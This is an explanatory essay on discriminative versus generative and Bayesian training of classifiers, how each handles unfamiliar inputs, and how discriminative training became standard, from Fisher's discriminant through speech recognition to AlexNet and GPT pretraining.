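# Discriminative training, its generative and Bayesian alternatives, and the recognition of unfamiliar inputs

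## What discriminative, generative and Bayesian training each learn

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, an email or a set of sensor readings, to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers build most classifiers by discriminative training, in which they give the model many inputs with the correct labels and adjust it until it predicts the label from the input. The model does not have to estimate how common such inputs are, or whether a new input resembles the old ones. This does little harm when new inputs come from the same source as the training data, but it matters more when they do not. For example, a classifier whose only classes are "cat" and "dog" will assign one of them to a picture of an airplane.

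Researchers have proposed two alternatives to discriminative training as remedies for classifiers that fail on unfamiliar inputs. Generative models describe how the inputs are distributed, and Bayesian methods track how much uncertainty about a model's parameters remains given the training data. Whether either could work depends on exactly what it learns, which takes some notation to explain.

### One joint probability, two terms

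Discriminative training fits p(y|x), the probability of the label y given the input x, or in some methods only a decision rule that maps x to y without probabilities. A generative model represents p(x), the distribution of the inputs, or p(x,y), the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Bishop and Lasserre (2007) explain in *Generative or Discriminative?* that these models are called generative because one can sample synthetic inputs from them.

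A generative classifier models p(x|y) for each class (what cats look like, what dogs look like) and turns these descriptions into a label prediction by Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), where p(x) is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all classes.

Here p(y) is the share of each class in the data. A density model is a generative model used only for the likelihood p(x) it assigns to an input, usually in the hope that a low likelihood marks an unusual input.

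The two kinds of training meet in a single identity, the product rule of probability in logarithms:

log p(x,y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) calls the first term on the right discriminative and the second generative. Fitting a generative classifier by maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable, which maximizes the sum of the two terms. Discriminative training keeps only the first. As Bishop and Lasserre point out, it therefore cannot learn from unlabelled examples, which could contribute only through log p(x).

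Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, explained more exactly what "dropping" p(x) means. The model can keep p(x) if p(x) has its own parameters, independent of those of p(y|x). The two are then fitted separately, and the choice of input model does not affect the classifier. In a generative classifier, the two terms share parameters, so fitting the inputs also affects the classification. Most practitioners accept the loss of p(x) for greater accuracy. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, found that discriminative learning has lower error once training data are plentiful.

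### From features to a loss

A neural network that models p(y|x) passes the input through layers that transform it into a list of numbers, the features, which are the activations of the last hidden layer. A final layer uses the features to compute one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. In an example from *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

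Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, if the picture shows a chicken, and 2.30 if it shows a dog. The cross-entropy summed over the training set is the first term of the identity with its sign reversed.

The softmax divides all the probability among the listed classes, so even a picture of a teapot ends up as some mixture of cat, chicken and dog. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all three logits leaves them unchanged. Cross-entropy alone therefore leaves the overall level of the logits free, and does not require the sum of the exponentiated logits to track how common an input is. Chang Ortega and colleagues work with a type of network that uses this freedom. They train the sum as a density for the input, up to a constant, so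 that the same network supplies both p(y|x) and p(x).

### Two overlapping classes

A case with a single measurement x shows the difference in numbers. Values from class −1 follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, values from class +1 a normal distribution with mean +1 and variance 1, and the two classes are equally common. Bayes' rule gives

p(y=+1|x) = exp(−(x−1)²/2) / [exp(−(x−1)²/2) + exp(−(x+1)²/2)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)).

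The x² terms cancel, leaving the logistic function of 2x, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Mitchell (2017), in *Generative and Discriminative Classifiers*, shows that two normal classes with equal variance always lead to a logistic curve, whose slope is the distance between the means divided by the variance, here 2/1. Logistic regression, the simplest discriminative classifier, fits the slope directly, and with enough data it arrives at 2 without estimating a mean or a variance.

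The density of the inputs, p(x), is the average of the two bell curves. Set beside the label probability, it looks like this:

| Input x | p(y=+1\|x) | p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

At x = 10 the classifier assigns class +1 a probability above 99.9999%. This is correct for the question it was built to answer, which is which of the two classes produced the input. If one of them did produce the value 10, class +1 is about 485 million times likelier to be the source. But neither class produces such values in practice. The classifier's confidence is lowest at x = 0, where inputs are most common, and approaches certainty far from 0, where there are practically none.

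For the pair x = 10, y = +1, log p(x,y) is about −42.1. The first term of the identity, log p(y|x), contributes only −0.000000002 of this, and the second, log p(x), contributes nearly all of it. The evidence that the input is unusual is therefore in the term that discriminative training drops.

A generative classifier would still predict the same label with the same confidence as a discriminative one. At x = 10, its log scores for the two classes are −42.1 and −62.1, while a discriminative classifier might have logits of +10 and −10. The difference is 20 in both cases, and the softmax depends only on that difference. The generative classifier also provides the density, but this helps only if somebody checks it. The example also favors density models because it specifies p(x) exactly, whereas a model of photographs has to estimate the density over many thousands of pixel values.

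### What a distribution over the slope adds

Ordinary training ends with one value for each parameter, say a slope of 1.9. Bayesian training starts with a prior, a distribution over plausible slopes, and weights each slope by how probable it makes the training data. The result is the posterior, the distribution over parameters given the data. In a network, the parameters are its weights. To predict, one averages the predictions of all the slopes, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Bishop and Lasserre note that the exact average is rarely tractable, so practitioners approximate it. A popular approximation is to train several networks separately, average their predictions and measure how far they disagree, which is called a deep ensemble.

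Suppose a handful of observations leaves every slope between 0.5 and 5 plausible. The probability of class +1 at x = 1 could then be anywhere from 62% to 99%. With thousands of observations, the plausible slopes cluster around 2, and the predicted probability approaches 88%. The spread that shrinks is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to determine the slope. The remaining 12% chance of error is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more data doesn't reduce it because the classes overlap.

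The Bayesian version adds uncertainty about the curve p(y|x), but not a model of the inputs. Slopes of 1.5 and 2.5 both give class +1 a probability above 99.9999% at x = 10, so averaging over them barely changes the prediction. More flexible models can disagree more widely away from the data than a single slope allows, but a posterior over versions of p(y|x) still contains no p(x). The choice between one parameter value and a posterior is separate from the choice between discriminative and generative training, since one can also put a posterior on the means and variances of a generative classifier.

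### Answering correctly and detecting a foreign input

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual division of OOD inputs into two kinds. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the known labels still apply, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a grainy photograph or a cartoon of a cat. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to no class the model was trained on, as when the same classifier receives a picture of an airplane.

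The model should therefore handle the two cases differently. A cartoon cat has a correct label, and users will mostly prefer that label to a warning. Li and colleagues give the example of medical images from different hospitals, where a model that only flagged every scan from an unfamiliar machine would be of little help. For the airplane, every available label is wrong, so the best the model can do is signal that the input belongs to none of the known classes. Open-set recognition is the combined task of classifying inputs from known classes and rejecting inputs from unknown ones. One method for this, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on extra, irrelevant inputs.

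The value x = 10 could be a case of either shift. The label "+1" is right if a faulty instrument added nine units to an ordinary measurement from class +1, but wrong if the measurement comes from something outside both classes. Confidence and density are the same in both cases, so we can't use either to tell the cases apart.

Engineers met this problem well before deep learning. In the early 1990s, Smyth wrote in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* that discriminative models have "no built-in mechanism" for detecting data unlike those they were trained on. The paper describes a monitor for the pointing system of a large antenna that tracks spacecraft. A discriminative network classified sensor readings as normal operation or one of three known faults. During one test, a brief disturbance of unknown origin affected the sensor readings, and the network assigned it to one of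 the known faults. A second version, which combined the network with a density model and an extra "unknown" class, labelled the disturbance unknown, and a later look at the raw data confirmed that something unusual had happened. The density model covered only two of the twelve input features, so its task was easy by present standards.

### Two measures of detection

A detector gives each input a strangeness score and flags inputs that score above some threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. FPR@95, a false positive rate, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better.

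If a detector gives twenty familiar photographs strangeness scores of 1 to 20, one at each whole number, and gives four foreign ones scores of 12.5, 18.5, 19.5 and 25, the foreign photographs outscore 12, 18, 19 and 20 of the familiar ones respectively. The foreign photograph therefore scores higher in 69 of the 80 pairs, an AUROC of 0.86. Accepting 95% of the familiar photographs means accepting every score up to 19, which includes two of the four foreign photographs, so FPR@95 is 50%. A detector can thus have a fairly high AUROC and still miss half of the foreign photographs at this threshold.

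The two-class example can produce more extreme results. If the foreign inputs cluster tightly around x = 10 and low confidence is used as the sign of strangeness, nearly every familiar input scores as stranger than nearly every foreign one. The AUROC is then close to 0, far worse than guessing, whereas using low density gives an AUROC close to 1. If the foreign cluster is at x = 0 instead, between the two classes, the results swap because confidence is low there and density is at its highest.

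### Language models: classifiers that add up to a generative model

Discriminative training is the standard, even though the best-known AI systems are called "generative AI". Many classifiers in everyday use, such as spam filters, are straightforwardly discriminative. Language models are both discriminative and generative.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By the product rule, the log-probability of a whole text is a sum with one term per token:

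log p(text) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

Each term has the form log p(y|x), where the input x is the text so far, the label y is the next token, and the classes are the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. The network computes a logit for each class, applies the softmax and takes the cross-entropy loss, as with the cat, the chicken and the dog. But each label becomes part of the next input, so the sum over a whole document includes the log probability of every token, and the classifiers together make a generative model of text.

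Such a model can also serve as a generative classifier. *Discriminative and Generative Transformer-based Models For Situation Entity Classification* (2021) describes one that predicts each word from a class label and the preceding words. The sum of these log-probabilities over a document is log p(x|y), and the model predicts the class with the highest p(x|y) p(y).

People mostly use language models in another way, to get an answer to a prompt. The identity from the beginning applies again:

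log p(prompt, answer) = log p(answer | prompt) + log p(prompt)

A chatbot draws its reply from the distribution in the first term. The second term can be computed from the same softmax outputs by adding up the terms for the prompt's tokens, but producing a reply does not require it. A generative model of text is therefore usually used as a discriminative model, with the prompt as the input and the answer as the label.

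## How discriminative training became the standard

Researchers took most of the twentieth century to settle on fitting p(y|x) without modeling p(x). In one field after another, they began by modeling the inputs in each class, found that real data violated the models' assumptions, and made fewer errors once they trained models to predict the label directly. Generative training returned in 2006 and again around 2018, both times mainly as a way to learn features for a discriminative classifier.

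### From iris flowers to heart disease

In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher published a method for telling species of iris apart by four measurements of the flower. His discriminant analysis combines the measurements into a weighted sum and picks the weights that maximize the gap between the species' average scores relative to the spread within each species. Although the method draws a boundary between species, its weights depend only on a summary of the flowers, namely the class means and the spread around them. A generative classifier that models each class as a normal distribution with the same spread estimates the same quantities and gets the same weights, up to scale.

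The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, estimates no probabilities, either of labels or of inputs. It also computes a weighted sum of the inputs, and it predicts +1 or −1 from the sign. The learning rule changes the weights only after a wrong prediction. It adds the input to the weights if the label was +1 and subtracts it if the label was −1, which moves the sum for that input towards the correct sign. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections.

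Users of logistic regression gradually adopted direct fitting. Truett, Cornfield and Kannel (1967) wanted to predict heart disease among residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, from seven measurements, including age, cholesterol and cigarettes smoked per day. They assumed that the measurements were normally distributed among both the sick and the healthy, estimated the means and covariances, and derived the logistic curve from those. But cigarettes per day are not normally distributed, because many people smoke none. Halperin, Blackwelder and Verter (1971) compared this method with fitting the curve's coefficients directly, and preferred direct fitting where the measurements were not normal.

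### Retraining speech recognisers

Speech recognition was a harder case for discriminative training because the generative approach worked well there. The standard generative model was the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states, such as the beginning, middle and end of a vowel. Each state emits short frames of sound according to its own distribution. To recognise a recording x, the system looks for the word sequence y with the highest p(x|y) p(y), where a separate language model supplies p(y). The system is therefore a generative classifier with a very large number of classes.

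Engineers fitted these models by maximum likelihood to recordings with correct transcripts. Jiang (2010), in *Discriminative training of HMMs for automatic speech recognition*, cites a proof that this leads to the best possible classifier if the model matches the true distribution of the data. Speech does not come from a hidden Markov model, however, so the guarantee does not apply. In 1986 Bahl and colleagues at IBM proposed a different criterion, maximum mutual information (MMI). With the language model held fixed, it amounts to maximising the sum over all recordings of

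log p(y|x) = log [ p(x|y) p(y) / Σ p(x|y′) p(y′) ],

where the sum in the denominator runs over every word sequence y′ the system could output. Suppose a recording of "fifteen" also fits the model of "fifty" rather well. Maximum likelihood adjusts only the model of "fifteen". MMI also changes the model of "fifty" so that it fits this recording less well. It gives most weight to the recordings whose correct transcript has a low probability, whereas maximum likelihood weights all recordings equally. According to Jiang, the IBM group got fewer errors this way on a small task with isolated words, and proved in 1988 that the criterion is superior when the model's assumptions are wrong.

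Neural network researchers were converging on the same criterion. In *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* (1989), Bridle proposed an output layer he called softmax, and proposed replacing the squared error then in use with the log-probability of the correct class. He showed that training a network this way is equivalent to MMI training. He also took a simple generative classifier with one normal distribution per class, wrote it as a network, and retrained it on a ten-class problem derived from measurements of speech sounds. Retraining raised accuracy on new data from 68% to 78% and moved the class means away from the actual averages of the data.

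That movement matters for recognising unfamiliar inputs, because a generative model retrained in this way may no longer describe how inputs are distributed. In the example of two bell curves with means of −1 and +1 and a variance of 1, the label probabilities depend on the distance between the means divided by the variance, which is 2. Means of −10 and +10 with a variance of 10 also give 2. Both models predict the same label probabilities for every x, so discriminative training does not favour the true one. But the second model gives x = 10 a density of 0.063 and x = 0 a density of 0.00085, which makes a value that practically never occurs 74 times likelier than one of the most common.

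Speech engineers wanted accurate transcripts, and for a decade discriminative training gave mixed results. In the early 1990s a group at Bell Labs developed a second criterion called minimum classification error, which approximates the number of wrong transcripts by a smooth function. Both criteria beat maximum likelihood on connected digits, but neither gave a significant improvement on large vocabularies. One obstacle was the denominator, since nobody can sum over every possible sentence. Another was that discriminative training reduced errors on the training recordings far more than on new ones. Many researchers concluded that the technique was useful only for improving small models. In 2000, Woodland and Povey set out to challenge that view in *Large Scale Discriminative Training for Speech Recognition*, using up to 265 hours of telephone conversations. They replaced the full sum with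 a lattice, a compact network of the plausible alternatives that an existing recogniser finds for each recording. They also weakened the language model during training, so that more wrong transcripts remained plausible and the acoustic model had more mistakes to learn from.

Two years later Povey and Woodland, in *Minimum Phone Error and I-Smoothing for Improved Discriminative Training*, added a criterion that counts errors in individual speech sounds. They reported these word error rates on about three hours of unseen conversations:

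| Training criterion | 68 hours of training data | 265 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 46.6% | 45.6% |
| MMI | 44.3% | 41.8% |
| MMI with smoothing | 43.8% | 41.4% |
| Minimum phone error with smoothing | 43.1% | 40.8% |

Training on nearly four times as much data, with a somewhat larger model, lowered the error rate by one point for maximum likelihood and by two and a half points for MMI. The smoothing pulls each parameter towards its maximum likelihood estimate, more strongly when there is little data for that parameter. Without smoothing, minimum phone error did very well on its own criterion during training, but with the smaller training set its error rate on new conversations was 50.7%, worse than that of maximum likelihood. The best discriminative system therefore still needed a generative estimate to avoid overfitting.

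In 2010 Jiang described discriminative training as the main reason error rates in speech recognition were falling. But the models being trained were still hidden Markov models. Jiang noted that no purely discriminative model had matched them on any significant speech task, because support vector machines and neural networks worked poorly on signals of varying length.

### Vapnik's advice and the support vector machine

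In the 1990s, the mathematician Vladimir Vapnik turned the preference for direct prediction into a general principle that someone with limited information should solve the problem at hand without first solving a more general one. In classification, estimating densities is the more general problem, because p(x|y) and p(y) determine the boundary between two classes, but many different densities give the same boundary. A dataset large enough to locate the boundary may be far too small to estimate the densities well.

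The support vector machine follows this advice more strictly than logistic regression does. It finds the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training examples on either side, with a penalty for examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. Only these examples and those exactly on the margin affect the result, so deleting all the others would give the same classifier. The standard version outputs a score rather than a probability, so it models neither p(x) nor p(y|x). A kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, allows curved boundaries with little extra computation.

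Vapnik (1999), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, wrote that all the necessary elements of the method had been known in the early 1970s. It became popular in the 1990s because it worked well on practical problems such as recognizing handwritten digits and sorting documents by topic. In 2001, Ng and Jordan referred to a "widely held belief" that discriminative classifiers are almost always preferable, which they went on to qualify.

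### Labelling sequences without modelling the words

Many language processing problems require a sequence of labels, such as the part of speech of each word in a sentence. Hidden Markov models were a common choice here too, with the parts of speech as hidden states that emit words. In *Conditional Random Fields* (2001), Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira argued that this wastes effort on modelling the words, which are already given when the model is used. It also restricts the evidence available to the model. The ending "-ing" and a capital first letter are both useful clues to a word's part of speech, but they overlap with the identity of the word. A generative model has to represent how such clues depend on each other, or else assume they are independent and count the same evidence twice.

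A conditional random field models only the labels given the words:

p(y|x) = exp( Σ wₖ fₖ(x,y) ) / Z(x)

Each fₖ is a clue, such as "this word ends in -ing and its label is verb", and wₖ is its learned weight. Z(x) is the sum of the same exponential over all possible label sequences, so the formula is a softmax with one class per sequence. Earlier discriminative models applied a separate softmax at each step, which caused what Lafferty and colleagues call label bias. A state with only one possible successor must pass all its probability to that successor, whatever the next observation is. On artificial data they designed to expose this problem, such a model had an error rate of 42%, compared with 4.6% for the conditional random field.

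They then compared the models on newspaper text labeled with 45 parts of speech, training them on half of a 1.1-million-word corpus. About 5% of the test words did not occur in the training half.

| Model | Error on all words | Error on words absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | 5.69% | 45.99% |
| Conditional random field | 5.55% | 48.05% |
| Conditional random field with spelling clues | 4.27% | 23.76% |

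Switching from generative to discriminative training improved the labelling very little by itself, and the discriminative model did slightly worse on unseen words. Nearly all of the improvement came from the spelling clues, which a discriminative model can use without modelling their distribution. The clues helped most in labelling unseen words correctly, but neither model had to detect that a word was new.

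### Attempts to combine the two

Some researchers tried to keep a generative model and improve its decisions. The Fisher kernel, which Jaakkola and Haussler, in *Exploiting generative models in discriminative classifiers*, introduced in 1998, uses the generative model to supply features. Given a model p(x|θ) with parameters θ, one computes for each input the gradient of log p(x|θ), which shows how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the probability of that input. The gradient has the same length for every input, even when the inputs are sequences of different lengths. Two inputs count as similar if they pull the parameters in similar directions:

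K(x₁,x₂) = g₁ᵀ I⁻¹ g₂

Here g₁ and g₂ are the two gradients, and the Fisher information matrix I corrects for the scale of the parameters. Any kernel classifier can use K as its kernel. Jaakkola and Haussler proved that, with unlimited data, the resulting classifier is never worse than the generative model alone, provided the model includes the class label as a hidden variable.

They tested the method on 9,350 fragments of roundworm DNA, some of which contained a boundary between coding and non-coding sections of a gene. They chose the worst generative model available, which gives every fragment the same probability. The kernel classifier built on it still consistently beat two better generative models, because the gradient depends on which letter is at each position and the discriminative classifier can learn from that. A more demanding test used hidden Markov models of proteins, which were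 then the best method for finding distant evolutionary relatives. The kernel again improved substantially on the generative model it came from.

Other hybrids mixed the two objectives. Raina, Shen and colleagues (2003), in *Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Models*, trained most parameters generatively and a small subset discriminatively. Others maximised a weighted average of log p(y|x) and log p(x,y), which sometimes gave the best predictions but did not correspond to any well-defined probability model. Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006), in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, found a formulation that does. It starts from Minka's observation that discriminative training amounts to giving p(y|x) and p(x) separate parameters. The hybrid has two sets, θ for the labels and θ̃ for the inputs, and a prior that favours similar values. In the version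 that Bishop and Lasserre describe, and leaving out the priors on each set by itself, training maximises

Σ log p(y|x,θ) + Σ log p(x|θ̃) − ‖θ − θ̃‖² / (2σ²),

where the first sum runs over the labelled examples and the second over all examples, labelled or not. When σ is close to zero, the two sets must be equal and the model is purely generative. When σ is very large, the sets are independent and the unlabelled data have no influence on the labels. In between, unlabelled examples shape θ̃, which in turn pulls θ along.

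Bishop and Lasserre tried this on two elongated clouds of 200 points each, with labels for only two points per cloud. They deliberately used a model that wrongly assumed the clouds were round. Purely generative training drew a boundary at right angles to the correct one, purely discriminative training used only the four labelled points, and an intermediate σ gave the best accuracy. An intermediate σ also did best on photographs of eight kinds of object, where 40 of 400 training images had labels. The hybrid doubles the number of parameters, and both experiments used small datasets with few labels. Its advantage when labels are scarce mattered less once researchers could collect millions of them.

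### The generative revival of 2006

Neural networks with many layers were out of favour in the early 2000s. In theory backpropagation, the standard method of computing how each weight affects the loss, could train them, but starting from random weights the deep networks often did worse than shallow ones. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, got around this by training one layer at a time without labels. Their building block, the restricted Boltzmann machine, is a generative model that relates visible units v, such as pixels, to hidden units h:

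p(v,h) ∝ exp( b·v + c·h + vᵀWh )

Training adjusts the connections W and the biases b and c to make the training images more probable. The activities of the hidden units then serve as the data for another machine, and this step is repeated for each higher layer. In the resulting deep belief network, the top two layers modelled features and labels jointly, so the whole network was a generative classifier. On a standard set of handwritten digits, it misclassified 1.25%, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine and 1.51% for the best ordinary network in the comparison. None of the three had built-in knowledge of image geometry.

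Hinton argued that labels alone provide little information for learning so many weights. A label that picks one of ten digits carries at most 3.3 bits, while the image has hundreds of pixels. Most people who adopted the method kept only the layer-by-layer generative pretraining. They started from the pretrained weights, put a softmax layer on top and trained the entire network discriminatively with the usual cross-entropy loss.

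In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) investigated the benefit of pretraining by training each network design from hundreds of random starting points. Pretraining might help the optimiser reach a lower training loss, or it might act as a regulariser, a constraint that favours solutions which carry over to new data. Most of the evidence favoured the second explanation. At the same training loss, pretrained networks had a lower test loss. Pretraining also made networks with small layers worse, as expected when a model with little capacity is constrained further. But an ordinary regulariser helps less as data accumulate, whereas the benefit of pretraining persisted even with a practically endless stream of new digit images. Erhan and colleagues suggested that pretraining places the weights in a favourable region, and that later training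 does not leave this region because the earliest examples have the most influence.

### AlexNet and supervised training from scratch

These experiments used S-shaped activation functions, which are almost flat over much of their range and so pass little signal back to the lower layers. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) replaced them with the rectifier, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. With plenty of labelled data, their deep networks did as well without pretraining as with it. Cireşan and colleagues (2010) had already reached an error rate of 0.35% on the handwritten digits with plain backpropagation, a fast graphics processor and slightly distorted copies of the training images.

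The most persuasive result came from the 2012 ImageNet competition, which used about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. AlexNet, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image. It had 60 million parameters, used rectifiers and learned by minimising cross-entropy from random starting weights. To limit overfitting, its developers trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the images and randomly switched off half of the units in some layers. When five such networks were combined, the right class was missing from their top five guesses for 16.4% of images. Adding two networks first trained on a larger labelled collection reduced this error rate to 15.3%. The runner-up had an error rate of 26.2% and used Fisher vectors, which are derived from the Fisher kernel and use the gradients of a generative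 model of small image patches.

AlexNet's developers wrote that they left out unsupervised pretraining to keep the experiments simple, though they expected it to help. Few computer vision researchers later tested this, because more labels and better architectures kept lowering the error. AlexNet showed that pretraining, which had been the main practical reason to model the inputs, was unnecessary when labels were plentiful. This does not refute the findings of Erhan and colleagues, who had used other activation functions and much smaller images.

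Speech recognition made the corresponding change at about the same time. Seide, Li and Yu (2011) kept the hidden Markov model's chain of states but replaced its distributions over sounds with a deep network that predicts the hidden state from the sound. On one test of telephone speech, the word error rate fell to 18.5%, from 27.4% for a discriminatively trained system of the older kind.

### Generative objectives return as pretraining

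Labels stayed expensive in many fields, above all in language, where text without labels is almost unlimited. Self-supervised pretraining uses such data by hiding part of an input and training a network to predict it from the rest. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues (2018) trained the first GPT model to predict the next word in several thousand books. For each classification task they then added a new output layer and continued training on labelled examples, with the objective

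log p(y|x) + 0.5 log p(x).

This is a weighted mixture of the discriminative and the generative term, much like the hybrids of the early 2000s. The generative term helped on the larger labelled datasets but not on the smaller ones. Google researchers published BERT later the same year. It learned by filling in hidden words, and its developers used only the discriminative term when they adapted it to a task.

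Many self-supervised methods in computer vision are non-generative and train a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same photograph. The masked autoencoder of He et al. (2021) returned to reconstruction. It hides 75% of an image and learns to fill in the missing pixels. After pretraining, they discarded the part of the network that produces pixels, added a classification layer to the rest and trained the resulting network with labels, reaching 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet. The finished classifier has features from a generative task, but it cannot compute how probable an image is. A few researchers classify with the generative model itself, such as a diffusion model, which produces images from noise. But most classifiers with pretrained features still end in a softmax layer and learn from labels by minimizing cross-entropy.

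## Why predicting the label directly usually wins

Discriminative training replaced generative training in speech, language and vision because it led to fewer errors. Vapnik's advice to avoid solving a more general problem than necessary suggests why, but not how much modeling p(x|y) first hurts or when it helps. Some of the discriminative advantage is statistical, and the rest comes from differences in computation and from what researchers choose to measure.

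### Wrong assumptions about the inputs

A generative classifier needs a model of p(x|y), and a fully general one is rarely feasible. Thirty yes-or-no features can combine in about a billion ways, so a complete table of p(x|y) would need about a billion entries per class. MIT's *Discriminative vs Generative Classification*, a set of lecture notes, uses this growth to motivate naive Bayes, a simple generative classifier that assumes the features are independent of each other within each class. It needs only 30 probabilities per class, and its score is a sum with one term per feature:

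log [ p(y=1|x) / p(y=0|x) ] = log [ p(y=1) / p(y=0) ] + Σ log [ p(xⱼ|y=1) / p(xⱼ|y=0) ]

Suppose spam and ordinary mail are equally common, and a message with a certain feature has a 75% probability of being spam, or odds of 3 to 1. If the dataset contains this feature ten times under different names, naive Bayes treats the ten columns as independent evidence and multiplies their odds. The result is 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, a probability of 99.998%, although the correct probability is still 75%.

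Logistic regression computes the same kind of sum, but it fits the total directly. If each column is coded as +1 or −1, any ten weights that add up to log 3, about 1.10, give the correct probability. Developers usually add a small penalty on large weights, which splits the total evenly, so each copy gets a weight of about 0.11.

Naive Bayes predicts "spam" whether its confidence is 75% or 99.998%, so its overconfidence causes errors only when other evidence disagrees. A second, independent feature might point to the right class 90% of the time, giving odds of 9 to 1. The best rule follows this stronger feature whenever the two disagree, and has an error rate of 10%. But naive Bayes counts three copies of the weaker feature as odds of 27 to 1, so it always follows the weaker feature and its error rate rises to 25%. Logistic regression's error rate stays at about 10% however many copies there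 are.

Real inputs are full of features that nearly duplicate each other, such as neighbouring pixels or the words "San" and "Francisco", but how much this hurts naive Bayes varies a lot. In *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017) found that naive Bayes sorted 90.0% of news articles into the right topic, compared with 92.1% for a discriminative neural network. The gap was much larger when predicting whether a review gave one, two, three, four or five stars, where naive Bayes was right 51.4% of the time and the network 59.6%. Not all of the difference comes from discriminative training, because the network could also use word order.

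Logistic regression also makes an assumption, that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, but it is a weaker one. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, point out that normal classes with a shared covariance satisfy it, as does a family of other distributions, whether or not the features are independent. Fitting the weighted sum directly doesn't require knowing which of these distributions is the true one.

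### What direct fitting costs when the generative model is true

If the assumptions about the inputs are correct, the generative classifier has the advantage. Efron (1975) calculated how large this advantage is for two normal classes with the same covariance. Logistic regression and discriminant analysis, which estimates the class means and the covariance, then both converge on the best possible boundary. With m training examples, each has an excess error above the optimum that shrinks in proportion to 1/m. Efron defined the efficiency of logistic regression as the excess error of discriminant analysis divided by that of logistic regression. An efficiency of 0.5 therefore means logistic regression needs twice as many examples to do equally well. Efron found typical values between one half and two thirds.

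Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, reprint Efron's figures for equally common classes and add the support vector machine:

| Distance between class means, in standard deviations | Lowest possible error | Efficiency of logistic regression | Efficiency of support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 0.872 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 0.541 |
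| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 0.290 |

The two bell curves with means of −1 and +1 are a distance of 2 apart, so logistic regression needs only 11% more data than discriminant analysis. At a distance of 4, it needs almost three times as much. Logistic regression learns little from an example whose label is already nearly certain, and most examples are like that when the classes are far apart. Discriminant analysis uses every example to estimate the means. Lee and Wang found the same ranking as in the theory in simulations with five features and 50 to 1,000 examples, so the figures are relevant to small datasets too.

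Direct fitting therefore needs more data than a correct generative model, by a constant factor. Extra data makes up for this disadvantage but can't correct a generative model with the wrong assumptions.

### Two error curves

Ng and Jordan studied the more common situation in which the assumptions may be wrong and the data are limited. They compared naive Bayes with logistic regression on the same features. With unlimited data, logistic regression can't do worse, because both classifiers draw a straight boundary and logistic regression finds the one with the fewest errors, while naive Bayes may settle on another. The proof covers a version of logistic regression that directly minimises the number of training errors. But naive Bayes can get close to its final error with far fewer examples. As the training set grows, its error falls quickly and levels off, while the error of logistic regression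 starts higher, falls for longer and ends lower.

Naive Bayes learns quickly because each of its parameters is a proportion, such as the share of spam messages that contain a certain word, and can be estimated without regard to the other features. The chance that a proportion estimated from m examples is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2mε²). With n features and two classes there are 2n proportions, so the chance that at least one is off by more than ε is at most 2n times this bound. Because the bound shrinks exponentially with m, a small increase in m makes up for a large increase in n. By this bound, with 100 features, about 1,800 examples per class are enough to get every proportion within five percentage points with 95% certainty, and raising the number of features to 10,000 increases that to only about 2,700.

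The number of training examples that naive Bayes needs thus grows with the logarithm of n, the number of features. For logistic regression, which has to fit all its weights together, it grows in proportion to n, so a hundred times as many features can require a hundred times as many examples.

A classifier can estimate the proportions accurately and still predict the wrong label, because its score is the sum of n terms, one for each feature, and the small errors in those terms can add up. Ng and Jordan therefore need another condition, which holds if a fixed fraction of the features is informative about the label and the features do not depend on each other too strongly. The size of the score then usually grows in proportion to n as well, so the errors rarely change its sign. This argument does not apply if only five features out of 10,000 matter.

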